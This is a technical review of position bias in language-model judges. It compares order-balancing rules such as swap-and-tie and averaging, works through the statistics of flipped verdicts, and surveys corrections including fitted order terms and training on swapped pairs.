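The best models from early 2026 are more consistent than any of these groups of people. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts on fewer than 4 percent of the MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. People changed theirs on under 10 percent of pairs in *PARIKSHA*, probably in part because they remembered their earlier verdicts, and the workers hired by Koo and colleagues did so on between 20 and 40 percent. The studies used different answers and different rules on ties,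 so the size of the models' advantage is uncertain.

Answer order still sways many of the models that researchers use as judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages, including older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 7B. Depending on the criterion, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders on only 62 to 66 percent of comparisons on average. They chose whichever answer came first both times on 13 to 18 percent, and whichever came second both times on 2 to 9 percent. Most of the remaining inconsistent pairs presumably involved a tie in one order. On average, the judges favored the first answer in every language, so switching between them would not reliably cancel the bias.

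People aren't less swayed by order than models in every kind of choice. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had people and language models choose from lists of 48 songs, and position apparently affected people much more. People are more likely to stop early when reading a long list than when comparing two answers. They may also assume that someone has put the best option first. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) describes programmers who believed that an AI coding tool had ranked its suggestions, including one who thought the top suggestion must be the closest to what they wanted. Raters who know that the order is random have no reason to assume this.

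The claim that people are less biased therefore holds for crowdworkers compared with most models of 2023, but not for people and models in general. On ordinary answers, the strongest model judges of 2026 are probably as consistent as human raters and may be more so. On nearly identical answers, the median model judge flipped on 45 percent of the edited stories in Mazur's test, but it is unknown how often people would flip if they had to pick a winner from those stories. People often decline to choose in such cases. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Arena voters declared a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35 percent between unrelated models.

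## What does judging both orders fix, and what does it leave?

A judge that favors the first slot gives neither of two systems an advantage if each appears first equally often. All the order-balancing rules rely on this, but they differ in how many verdicts they need and in how they treat a pair whose winner changes with the order.

### Rules for balancing the order

The rule that needs the fewest judgments picks a random order for each pair and uses one verdict. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives it as a short program. The program randomly chooses which answer appears as Response 1 and, if it has swapped the answers, converts the verdict back before returning it. This rule can't detect whether a verdict flips when the order is reversed, because the judge sees each pair only once.

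The other rules use two verdicts per pair, one in each order.

| Rule | Verdicts per pair | Treatment of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Random order once | 1 | Unseen; the random order picks the winner |
| Swap-and-average | 2 | Each answer gets about half a win |
| Swap-and-tie | 2 | The pair becomes a tie |
| Dropping flipped pairs | 2 | The pair leaves the data |
| Sending flips to another judge | 2, plus 2 for each flip | The other judge decides |

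*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* used swap-and-tie in 2023 and called it the conservative choice. It described randomizing the order as a more aggressive choice that can work at a large scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommended swap-and-tie in 2026.

If the judge returns only a winner and a tie counts as half a win, swap-and-average and swap-and-tie give the same win rate. They can differ when the judge may also declare a tie. An answer that wins in one order and ties in the other gets 0.75 of a win from swap-and-average but 0.5 from swap-and-tie.

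A second judge should also see both orders, or its own position bias would decide the pairs on which the first judge was least steady. If the first judge flips on 15 percent of pairs and only those pairs go to the second, the average is 2.3 verdicts per pair. The second opinion may not be very independent, though. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies on which a user had already voted. Three of the judges were cheap models from different companies. On pairs where all three named a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8 percent of the time, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim point out that the user may have picked the worse reply in some of these cases. For pairs with a strong order effect, Yin and colleagues suggest further evaluation or review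 by a person.

### Balancing the order across people

People may remember a pair they have already judged, so balancing the order across raters is easier than showing each rater both orders. With four raters per pair, two can see answer *i* first and two can see answer *j* first. Three raters can't split evenly, but the researcher can show *i* first to two of them on half the pairs and to one of them on the other half. Each rater should also see each system first about equally often, so that one rater's strong preference for a position doesn't favor one system.

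Splitting the two orders unevenly among raters still leaves a small bias in each pair. If each rater picks the first of two equal answers 55 percent of the time, and two of three raters see *i* first, the majority picks *i* 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent when all three see *i* first. Reversing the split on a similar pair gives 47.5 percent, so neither system gains an advantage across the two pairs.

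Swap-and-tie works badly when two raters each see one order, because it turns their differences of taste into ties. With raters like those in *PARIKSHA*, about 30 percent of pairs would become ties for this reason alone.

### What averaging does to a preference

In the log-odds model, if the quality gap *s* is 0.5 and the order term *b* is 2, answer *i* has log-odds of 2.5 in the first slot and −1.5 in the second. It therefore wins 92 percent of the time from the first slot and 18 percent from the second, an average of 55 percent. With the same quality gap and no order effect, a judge would pick *i* 62 percent of the time. Averaging removes the advantage of the slot but also makes the preference look weaker than it is.

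Cai and colleagues prove that under this model averaging always pulls a real preference toward one half when there is an order effect. It never pulls the preference past one half, so the answer that the judge rates higher stays ahead. For small gaps, the shrinkage is close to a constant factor:

$$\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\approx 4q(1-q)\,s,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}$$

Here *p̄* is the averaged probability that *i* wins, and *q* is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equal answers. With *b* = 2, *q* is 0.88 and the factor is 0.42, so the judge's preference appears less than half as strong as it is. With *b* = 0.5, the factor is 0.94 and the loss hardly matters.

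Averaging the two orders shrinks large gaps by a smaller proportion than small ones, so it distorts ratings as well as compressing them. Suppose *b* is 2, and the judge rates answer A above B by 2 and B above C by 2, so A is above C by 4. The averaged win rates are 74 percent for A against B and for B against C, and 94 percent for A against C. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two rates would predict 89 percent for the third. Cai and colleagues prove that, except by coincidence, no set of scores fits all three averaged probabilities exactly, although the error can be small when *b* is small.

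Averaging the log-odds instead gives (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5, which recovers *s* exactly and converts to 62 percent. This works as long as *b* stays the same when the two answers swap places, even if it differs from pair to pair. For example, it would work for a judge that favors the first of two good answers and the second of two poor ones.

Log-odds are hard to estimate for a judge that returns only a letter. If the judge gives the same letter every time, its estimated log-odds are infinite. The alternative is to fit an order term to many pairs at once.

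### How the treatment of flips changes a result

Suppose a judge compares a system with a fixed baseline on 100 questions, in both orders. The system wins both times on 40 questions and loses both times on 20. On the other 40, the verdict flips when the order changes. If each flip counts as half a win, the system scores (40 + 20)/100 = 60 percent. If the researcher drops the flips, it scores 40/60 = 67 percent. On the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use, these scores correspond to leads over the baseline of about 70 and 120 points.

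The choice can also reverse a ranking. In this example, a second system faces the same baseline and has fewer flips.

| System | Wins | Losses | Flips | Score, flips as half-wins | Score, flips dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 58 | 32 | 10 | 63% | 64% |

The second system ranks higher if flips count as half-wins, but the first ranks higher if flips are excluded. The half-win score covers all 100 questions, while the other score covers only those on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders, which are a different set for each system.

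Dropping flips has another effect when the judge is noisy. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent draws from the log-odds model, then

$$\frac{P(i\text{ wins both})}{P(i\text{ loses both})}=e^{s+b}\cdot e^{s-b}=e^{2s}$$

Judging each pair in both orders and dropping the pairs where the verdict flips cancels the order term *b*, but doubles the log-odds *s* that answer *i* wins. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, *i* wins both times on about 17 pairs in 100 and loses both times on 6, and the verdict flips on 77. The win rate for *i* is 73 percent if the flips are dropped and 55 percent if each counts as half a win. Without an order effect, it would be 62 percent.

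A judge's verdicts can flip on a large share of pairs. When Feng and colleagues reversed 1,120 pairs, the second judgment did not mirror the first on 25 percent of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent for Qwen3 4B and 76 percent for Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues found a set of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always flipped toward the second slot. On those summaries, swap-and-tie would remove that slot's advantage but leave little information about which ones Haiku preferred.

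Some flips come from noise, and these rules treat them the same as flips caused by order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on identical prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5 percent of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76 to 82 percent, depending on the order of the answers. Recording a tie is reasonable when a verdict changes by chance, but the number of ties then overstates the effect of order.

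How flips are counted also affects a judge's measured agreement with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66 percent of first-turn comparisons when flips counted as ties. With ties and flips removed, agreement rose to 85 percent, but the number of comparisons fell from 1,343 to 859. Part of the increase comes from having fewer possible verdicts, because random guessing would agree 33 percent of the time with three verdicts and 50 percent with two. Agreement between people rose from 63 to 81 percent under the same change.

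### Twice the verdicts or twice the questions

Judging both orders doubles the number of verdicts. A researcher could spend the same money on new questions, each judged once in a random order. Let μ be a system's win rate and *F* the share of pairs that flip. With flips as half-wins, the variance of the measured win rate is

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-F/4}{n}\ \text{ for } n \text{ pairs in both orders},\qquad \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{2n}\ \text{ for } 2n \text{ pairs judged once}$$

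Judging each question in both orders gives a more precise result than judging twice as many questions once only if the flip rate *F* is greater than 2μ(1 − μ), where μ is the system's win rate. For a system that wins 60 percent of the time, that threshold is 48 percent. Most judges flip less often than that, so their second verdict on a pair usually repeats the first and adds less information than a verdict on a new question. At a flip rate of 15 percent, 100 questions judged in both orders give a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 questions judged once.

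New questions aren't always available. A benchmark may have a fixed set, and each new question needs an answer from every system. With only 100 questions, judging each pair of answers in both orders lowers the standard error from 4.9 to 4.5 points. It also ensures that each system appears first half the time, although a researcher can arrange that with single verdicts by using each order for half the questions.

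Judging both orders mainly adds a way to measure how often the verdict flips when the order changes, which single verdicts can't provide. A compromise that needs fewer judgments is to judge a sample of pairs in both orders, to find out how often the judge flips and in which direction, and to judge each remaining pair once in a random order.

Judging the second order often costs little money. Han and Kim spent about $157 on judging and collected 60,000 replies, or roughly a quarter of a cent per reply. At that price, a second order costs about $10 for 4,000 pairs and about $2,600 for a million pairs of training data. Larger judges and longer answers would cost more.

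### Recovering a fragile preference

Yin and colleagues object that balancing can't recover a fragile preference from a judge whose replies hardly vary. At temperature 0, a judge with *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 2 always picks whichever answer comes first. Choosing one order at random therefore makes the winner random, and averaging both orders gives each answer half the win, as it would with an indifferent judge.

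Their remedy is to sample repeatedly in both orders at a higher temperature, the same test that revealed preferences behind most of their color pairs. With the same *s* and *b*, answer *i* would win 55 percent of the verdicts at temperature 1. An answer's share of the verdicts also roughly measures how strongly the judge prefers it, so an 80 percent share indicates a stronger preference than a 60 percent share.

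The method needs many verdicts when *b* is large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 55 percent share at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 150 verdicts in each order, three times as many as Yin and colleagues collected. That might be reasonable for one hiring decision, but not for each of the thousands of pairs behind a leaderboard. The method also assumes that raising the temperature doesn't change which answer the judge prefers.

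Some newer judges don't let users set the temperature, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, three of the five judges that Han and Kim used. Repeated sampling may still work with these three, because their replies varied without it. When Han and Kim ran swap-and-tie three times on about 500 pairs, each of the three gave a different result at least once on 13 to 19 percent of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at temperature 0, gave the same result every time, so repeating its prompts would have revealed nothing new.

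The objection is much weaker for rankings built from many pairs. Suppose the judge prefers system A's answer on all 100 questions, but only 30 of those preferences are strong enough to hold in both orders. At temperature 0, A wins 30 pairs and splits the other 70, for a score of 65 percent. This score understates A's lead but still ranks A first, and neither system benefits from its position. *Pair Difficulty Matters* similarly argues that inconsistency on close pairs often does little harm to a ranking.

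The reply assumes that a judge's weak and strong preferences mostly favor the same system. Suppose the judge slightly prefers A on 80 questions and strongly prefers B on the other 20. If the 80 slight preferences all flip when the order is swapped, A scores 40 percent and B scores 60 percent, although the judge prefers A's answer four times as often. Dropping the flips would give B every remaining win. Sampling each pair many times and recording the more frequent winner could restore A's 80 percent. This pattern could arise if A is usually a little better but sometimes fails badly, and a researcher might then want B to rank higher.

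### Does balancing improve agreement with people?

Soumik (2026), in a paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested swap-and-tie on five judges. The test used 400 MT-Bench pairs with human verdicts and 200 LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap-and-tie | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap-and-tie |
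|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Every judge improved on MT-Bench, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of the improvement may have come from judges declaring more ties, since a judge that rarely declares a tie will miss most of the comparisons that humans judged to be ties.

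Every judge did worse with swap-and-tie on LLMBar, and Soumik recommends against swapping on material of this kind. But the scoring made a loss almost inevitable. A tie counted as wrong whenever one answer was labeled the winner, so a judge got credit only if it was right in both orders. Apart from random variation, that can't happen more often than being right in one order. Giving half credit for ties created by flips would instead produce the average accuracy over the two orders. The result is a good reason to avoid swap-and-tie when a task requires a definite answer, but it doesn't show that seeing both orders made the judges worse.

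Swap-and-tie worked better when the judge was more consistent. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts were ties on 32.8 percent of MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik asked it to score several criteria and reason step by step, ties fell to 12.5 percent and agreement with people rose from 58.8 to 69.5 percent.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reports a more controlled comparison, although it rearranged the score levels in a rubric instead of swapping two answers. Six open models scored each story or summary ten times with the levels in their usual order and ten times with balanced orders. In 8 of 12 cases, balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings, by about 0.02 to 0.08.

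Judges with a strong position bias, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, improved the most. However, Gemma 3 12B had a strong bias on the stories and did not detectably improve. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70 percent of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87 percent, but repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8 percent.

The experimenters gave both methods ten judgments to separate the effect of removing bias from the general benefit of averaging. At temperature 0, though, ten identical prompts produce almost identical replies, so the fixed method averaged nearly the same judgment ten times, while the balanced method averaged ten different ones. Other harmless changes to the prompt might have produced some of the same improvement.

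Balancing had a larger effect on which answer scored highest. When the judges scored four answers to the same prompt, switching from the usual order to the balanced set changed the top-scoring answer on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. A developer who uses a judge to select one answer could therefore get a different one even if the overall correlation with people hardly changed.

### Cycles that survive the swap

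A judge's verdicts can also contradict each other across pairs. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three can fit all its verdicts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened with two now-obsolete judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared the results from averaging each judge's preferences over both orders with those from using a single random order.

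When the results from both orders were averaged, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. Averaging reduced its cycles by 17 to 44 percent compared with using a random order. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 21 to 23 percent of instructions, and averaging made them slightly more common. This was little better than chance, since deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. After averaging canceled GPT-3.5 Turbo's position bias, many of its preferences were close to one half, so tiny differences decided the winner.

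Under the log-odds model, averaging the two orders always keeps the higher-scoring answer ahead, so it should remove every cycle not caused by noise. Any remaining cycles must come from noise or from a judge that values an answer differently depending on its opponent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria may change between comparisons. They found cycles even among instructions where swapping the order changed none of the three verdicts, so order can't be the only cause. But cycles were much more common where the swap changed at least one verdict.

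The contradictions mostly disappeared when whole systems were compared. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over the full set of instructions. They found no cycles in the overall win rates when they averaged both orders, and only a few when the order was random. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72 percent of comparisons and GPT-4o won 68 percent.

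### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer would pick the same answer in either order, so judging both orders would not correct its mistakes. The same is true of a preference for formatting. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices favored the formatted version by a net 76 percentage points, and swap-and-tie changed the judges' formatting preference by no more than about 6 points.

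In Han and Kim's study, the most consistent judges were not the ones that agreed best with people. The table shows the share of pairs for which each judge gave the same outcome in both orders, alongside two measures of its agreement with people. Kappa measures agreement on individual pairs, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. The rank correlation compares the judge's ranking of nine systems with the ranking from human votes, and is 1 when the two are identical.

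| Judge | Same outcome in both orders | Kappa with human votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim excluded tie votes, so every tie their rule created counted as a disagreement. Each vote also records one user's preference, and the preferred reply may not be the more accurate one. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

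Even so, the judges had preferences that changing the order couldn't remove. Human votes placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both placed it fourth. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so position in the prompt doesn't explain the higher rank.

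## Which other corrections work?

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts and makes real preferences look weaker than they are. Researchers have therefore tried estimating the effect of order and subtracting it, training judges to ignore order, and changing the task so that order matters less.

### Estimating the order term

A researcher who has a good estimate of a judge's order term *b* can have the judge compare most pairs only once, then subtract its lean toward one slot. Cai and colleagues do this with DIAL, a statistical method that fits one order term for each judge, along with that judge's score for each system. DIAL then uses a small number of human verdicts to adjust the judges' shared ranking, because a judge can still disagree with people after its lean is removed.

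The method was tested on over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair judged in both orders. The answers came from 20 systems in Chatbot Arena, six in MT-Bench and five in PandaLM, a benchmark with human verdicts on short answers. The estimated order terms differed in size and direction, and were generally larger for judges whose verdicts changed more often when the answers were swapped.

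A loop of comparisons can reveal *b* without any swapped pairs, but only if two conditions hold. If each system is a point and each comparison is a line between two points, the lines must connect all the systems, and at least one closed loop must have a nonzero total. The total is the number of steps around the loop that go from the system listed first to the one listed second, minus the number that go the other way.

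Even a fixed alphabetical order can pass. Suppose the log-odds that the first system wins are 1.5 for A before B, 1.5 for B before C and 2.5 for A before C. The loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, with a minus sign because the last step goes against the presentation order. If the scores are additive, A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, so *b* is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.5.

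A common leaderboard design compares every new system with the same baseline and always shows the new system first. This design can't separate a lean toward the first slot from a real difference in quality, because a lean of *b* looks exactly like every new system being better by *b*. With one baseline, the comparisons form no loops. With several baselines they do, but each loop has as many steps from a new system to a baseline as in the other direction, so the lean cancels out. The lean doesn't change the ranking among the new systems, but it does distort their lead over the baselines, and collecting more verdicts in the same order won't correct that.

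The alphabetical estimate also assumes that a judge's preference for A over C equals the sum of its preferences for A over B and B over C. Suppose a judge has no order effect and prefers A to B by 1 and B to C by 1, but prefers A to C by only 1.5 because it weighs different qualities in that comparison. The calculation would then give an order effect of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, although the judge has none. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that real judges contradict themselves across pairs, so including some swapped pairs is safer.

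Judging only a few pairs in both orders may be enough to correct for order effects. Cai and colleagues took the five judges most sensitive to order, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept all their verdicts in one order but only 5 percent in the other, which is about 1.05 verdicts per pair instead of 2. They then used these verdicts to predict human choices. Pooling the verdicts and ignoring order made the predictions markedly worse. With fitted order terms, the predictions were about as good as with balanced data on all three benchmarks.

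They also added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90 percent of the time, whatever it contained. These judges worsened the results of the methods that ignored order, but not DIAL's. This was an easy test for DIAL, though, because its formula can describe such a judge exactly, as one with no preferences and an order term of 2.2.

### When the order term varies with quality

DIAL assumes that *b* is the same for every pair a judge sees. In one simulation, Cai and colleagues instead let *b* vary at random from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The rank correlation with the true human ranking fell from 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than the 0.89 from 800 human verdicts alone.

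Random variation in a judge's order effect mostly averages out, but variation that depends on answer quality doesn't. A judge whose lean reverses between good and poor answers, as it did for the judges Yin and colleagues tested, can have a fitted order term near zero. Suppose its true order term is +1 among the best systems on a leaderboard. If two of them are equally good and always appear in the same order, the first wins 73 percent of the time. With a fitted order term near zero, the model attributes those extra wins to quality and gives the first system a false lead of 1. Among the worst systems, the same error favors the second system.

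If every pair were judged in both orders, the two errors would offset each other within each pair. The constant order term therefore fails in the designs where it is attractive, which save comparisons by not judging every pair in both orders. A researcher could let *b* vary with the pair's average quality, but estimating that variation requires swapped pairs at every quality level, and the DIAL experiments don't test this approach.

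An order term may not carry over to different material either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an order term of +0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it compared short factual answers. On the summaries that Zhang and colleagues used, the model's order term was about −4.7.

### What verdicts can't reveal

Cai and colleagues left out ties, which made up 7 to 11 percent of the verdicts on each benchmark. They acknowledge that a judge may declare ties more often in one order than in the other, which would also be a position effect. Forbidding ties doesn't solve the problem, because the judge then has to record them as wins.

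Suppose a judge must choose between answers *i* and *j*, and picks *i* 60 percent of the time. It may never see a tie, and prefer *i* 60 percent of the time and *j* 40 percent. Or it may see a tie half the time, prefer *i* 30 percent of the time and *j* 20 percent, and split the ties three to two in favor of *i*. Zhang and colleagues prove that any other tie rate below 100 percent would also fit this result.

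Reversing the order doesn't reveal the ties. Let *t* be the share of verdicts that would be ties if the judge could declare them, and let *a* be the probability that the judge gives a forced tie to the first slot. If order affects only the ties, then

$$P(i\text{ wins from first})-P(i\text{ wins from second})=(2a-1)\,t$$

A judge that considers 20 percent of pairs tied and always picks the first answer in those pairs has a difference of 20 percentage points. So does a judge that considers 40 percent tied and picks the first answer in three quarters of them. A judge with no ties could show the same difference if the order reversed some of its preferences. A researcher can correct for the difference without knowing which kind of judge produced it, but can't tell from forced choices how many preferences the order reversed.

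Zhang and colleagues' BayesJudge method allows ties and uses both presentation orders. For each pair, it estimates the probability that each answer is better and the probability that they tie. It also estimates how presentation order affects each judge and what errors each human rater typically makes. On a set of news summaries, the pairs with more uncertain estimates tended to be those on which people disagreed. The method needs two verdicts per pair from each model judge, as an ordinary swap test does, but it gives more information about the verdicts that change when the order is swapped.

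Position is still easier to correct than most other biases, because an answer can change places without changing its text. Xu and colleagues prove that this isn't true of a preference for elaborate answers. In their model, each answer has a quality θ and a marker *x*, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. With answer *i* in the first slot, its log-odds of winning are

$$(\theta_i-\theta_j)+c\,(x_i-x_j)+b$$

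where *c* is the judge's preference for elaboration. An elaborate answer with a quality of 2 and a judge with *c* = 1 give the same verdicts as an answer with a quality of 3 and a judge with *c* = 0. Both add up to 3, and the comparisons reveal only the sum. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing *c* and adjusting the qualities to match never made the model fit any worse, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

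Their solution works like a swap test for length. They write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so the judge's choice between the two directly shows its preference for elaboration. Without such pairs, a correction for length has to assume that longer answers aren't really better. In a test designed to make that assumption true, Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts identified 82 percent of the five best answers with the correction, up from 50 percent without it. On machine-written summaries that people had scored, where longer ones tended to be better, a similar correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52 to 43 percent.

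Xu and colleagues also report that voting over both orders did no better than counting wins, at 61 percent each. This is weak evidence about the value of swapping, because their full sets of verdicts already contained both orders of every pair.

### Training on swapped pairs

A developer who controls a judge's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can try to remove the bias from the judge itself. The oldest method adds a second copy of each training example with the answers and the label reversed. The better answer then comes first in exactly half the examples, so favoring either position no longer helps the judge match the labels. This doubles the training data but adds no calls when the judge is in use.

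In *JudgeLM* (2023), Zhu, Wang and Wang used swapped examples to train an early set of models specifically for judging. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removing the swapped copies from a judge's training data lowered its RewardBench score from 88.1 to 86.8. The copies therefore improved accuracy slightly, but RewardBench doesn't measure how often verdicts flip when the answers change places.

Swapped copies don't guarantee a consistent judge. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on 500 pairs, placing the better answer first and then second. The 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM lost 32 percent of its correct verdicts after the swap. Qwen3 8B, a general model, lost 46 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 8 percent. Before the swap, JudgeLM had chosen the better answer in only about half the pairs, so weak judgment may explain many of its flips.

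That test also counts flips in only one direction. A judge that favors the second slot will rarely switch away from the better answer when it moves there, so the judge can score well despite a strong bias. Counting flips in both directions would have shown the bias.

### Rewarding the right answer in both orders

Ordinary training scores a judge separately on each order of a pair. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets the same average reward as one that picks at random. In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) trained judges with reinforcement learning and added a reward for getting the same pair right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer never gets this added reward, one that picks at random gets it a quarter of the time, and one that always identifies the better answer gets it every time.

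The reward has to depend on whether the judge is right as well as on whether it picks the same answer in both orders. A reward for consistency alone would also encourage a judge that always picks the longer answer.

Zhou and colleagues instead trained a judge on misleading examples. They took pairs with known labels and gave the worse answer a cue that judges tend to like, such as confident wording, impressive formatting or a favorable position, covering 12 biases in all. They first trained the judge to imitate about a hundred GPT-4o explanations for each bias, then trained it further with a reward for correct verdicts. The table compares Qwen2.5 7B trained this way with the same model trained without the misleading examples.

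| Measure | No training | Ordinary training | With misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts lost after adding a cue | 26.9% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 71.8% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy on pairs with a cue | 61.4% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| RewardBench, right in both orders | 68.3% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 37.1% | 53.4% | 49.7% |

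Training on the misleading examples halved the judge's sensitivity to the cues but slightly lowered its scores on the two benchmarks that required a correct verdict in both orders. Zhou and colleagues reported only a combined post-training result for all the biases, so the improvement in position bias alone is unknown. The benchmark scores provide no evidence that the misleading examples made the judge more consistent across orders than ordinary training did.

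The trained judge was also more accurate on pairs with a cue than on the original pairs. A judge that had learned to ignore the cues should do about equally well on both. The difference suggests it had learned to count a cue as evidence against an answer, which helps only when the cue is attached to the worse answer. For position, the misleading version always put the worse answer first. If the rest of the training data doesn't balance this, the judge could learn to favor the second slot, and a test that counts only flips toward the first slot would not detect this.

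Adding more misleading examples didn't steadily improve results. Sensitivity was lowest, at 10.8 percent, with one misleading example for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, it was 11.9 percent, and accuracy on RMB, another benchmark of human preferences, fell from 60.7 to 53.2 percent.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in three stages. It first learned to follow a scoring guide. It then learned to prefer sound judgments over biased ones, using examples that varied features such as answer order and length. Finally, it was rewarded when its separate scores for two answers matched its direct comparison of them. Agreement with PandaLM's human labels rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent.

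Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the stage meant to reduce bias. Without that stage, agreement was still 75.7 percent, and including it added 1.1 points, or roughly ten verdicts. The sound judgments in that stage came from a stronger model, so the judge may have gained general skill as well as resistance to bias. Yang and colleagues also report higher "consistency", meaning agreement between separate scores and direct comparisons. They don't report a swap test, so the size of any reduction in position bias is unclear.

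### Does accuracy rise with consistency?

Accuracy and consistency can rise together, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 20, and flips on the other 20. Each flip gives one right verdict and one wrong one, so the judge's average accuracy is 70 percent. If training removes the flips but settles those pairs at random, the judge will be right on about 70 pairs and wrong on about 30. Its consistency will rise from 80 to 100 percent, but its average accuracy will stay at about 70 percent.

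A benchmark that requires a correct verdict in both orders would still show an improvement from 60 to 70 percent. This may explain part of what Zhou and colleagues found. Ordinary training raised Qwen2.5 7B's RewardBench score by 12 points under that rule, but raised its accuracy on their original pairs by only about one point. The two tests used different pairs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Developers can tell whether a judge has become more accurate or only more consistent by reporting its average accuracy over the two orders alongside its consistency.

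### Scoring each answer alone

Pointwise scoring removes the order of the answers because the judge sees only one at a time. It needs two calls for a single pair, but with many systems it needs far fewer calls than pairwise comparison. Ranking 20 systems on one question takes 20 scores, compared with 190 pairwise comparisons, or 380 if each pair is judged in both orders.

Scoring answers separately often produces a different winner than comparing them directly. Yang and colleagues tested seven general models on their benchmark and found that the two methods agreed on only 49 to 61 percent of it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave two shortened versions of a sentence scores of 6 and 8, but called them a tie when comparing them directly. For the judge that Yang and colleagues trained, agreement was 66 percent. Switching to separate scores therefore changes many verdicts besides those that position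 had decided.

Whether the new verdicts are better depends on the material. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that judges on LLMBar were more vulnerable to the worse answer's superficial appeal when comparing answers directly than when scoring each one alone. Their own method, which asks the judge to analyze each answer separately before comparing them, improved results on LLMBar and did better than separate scores on the more ordinary answers in MT-Bench. The final step still presents both answers in some order, so it can have a position bias.

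Models trained to give a single score, such as reward models, are another option. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B as a scorer, and it reached 90.6 percent on RewardBench and 58.3 percent on JudgeBench. The version that compared answers reached 79.7 and 49.7 percent. Part of the difference comes from how the two were evaluated, since the comparing judge had to be right twice and the scorer only once.

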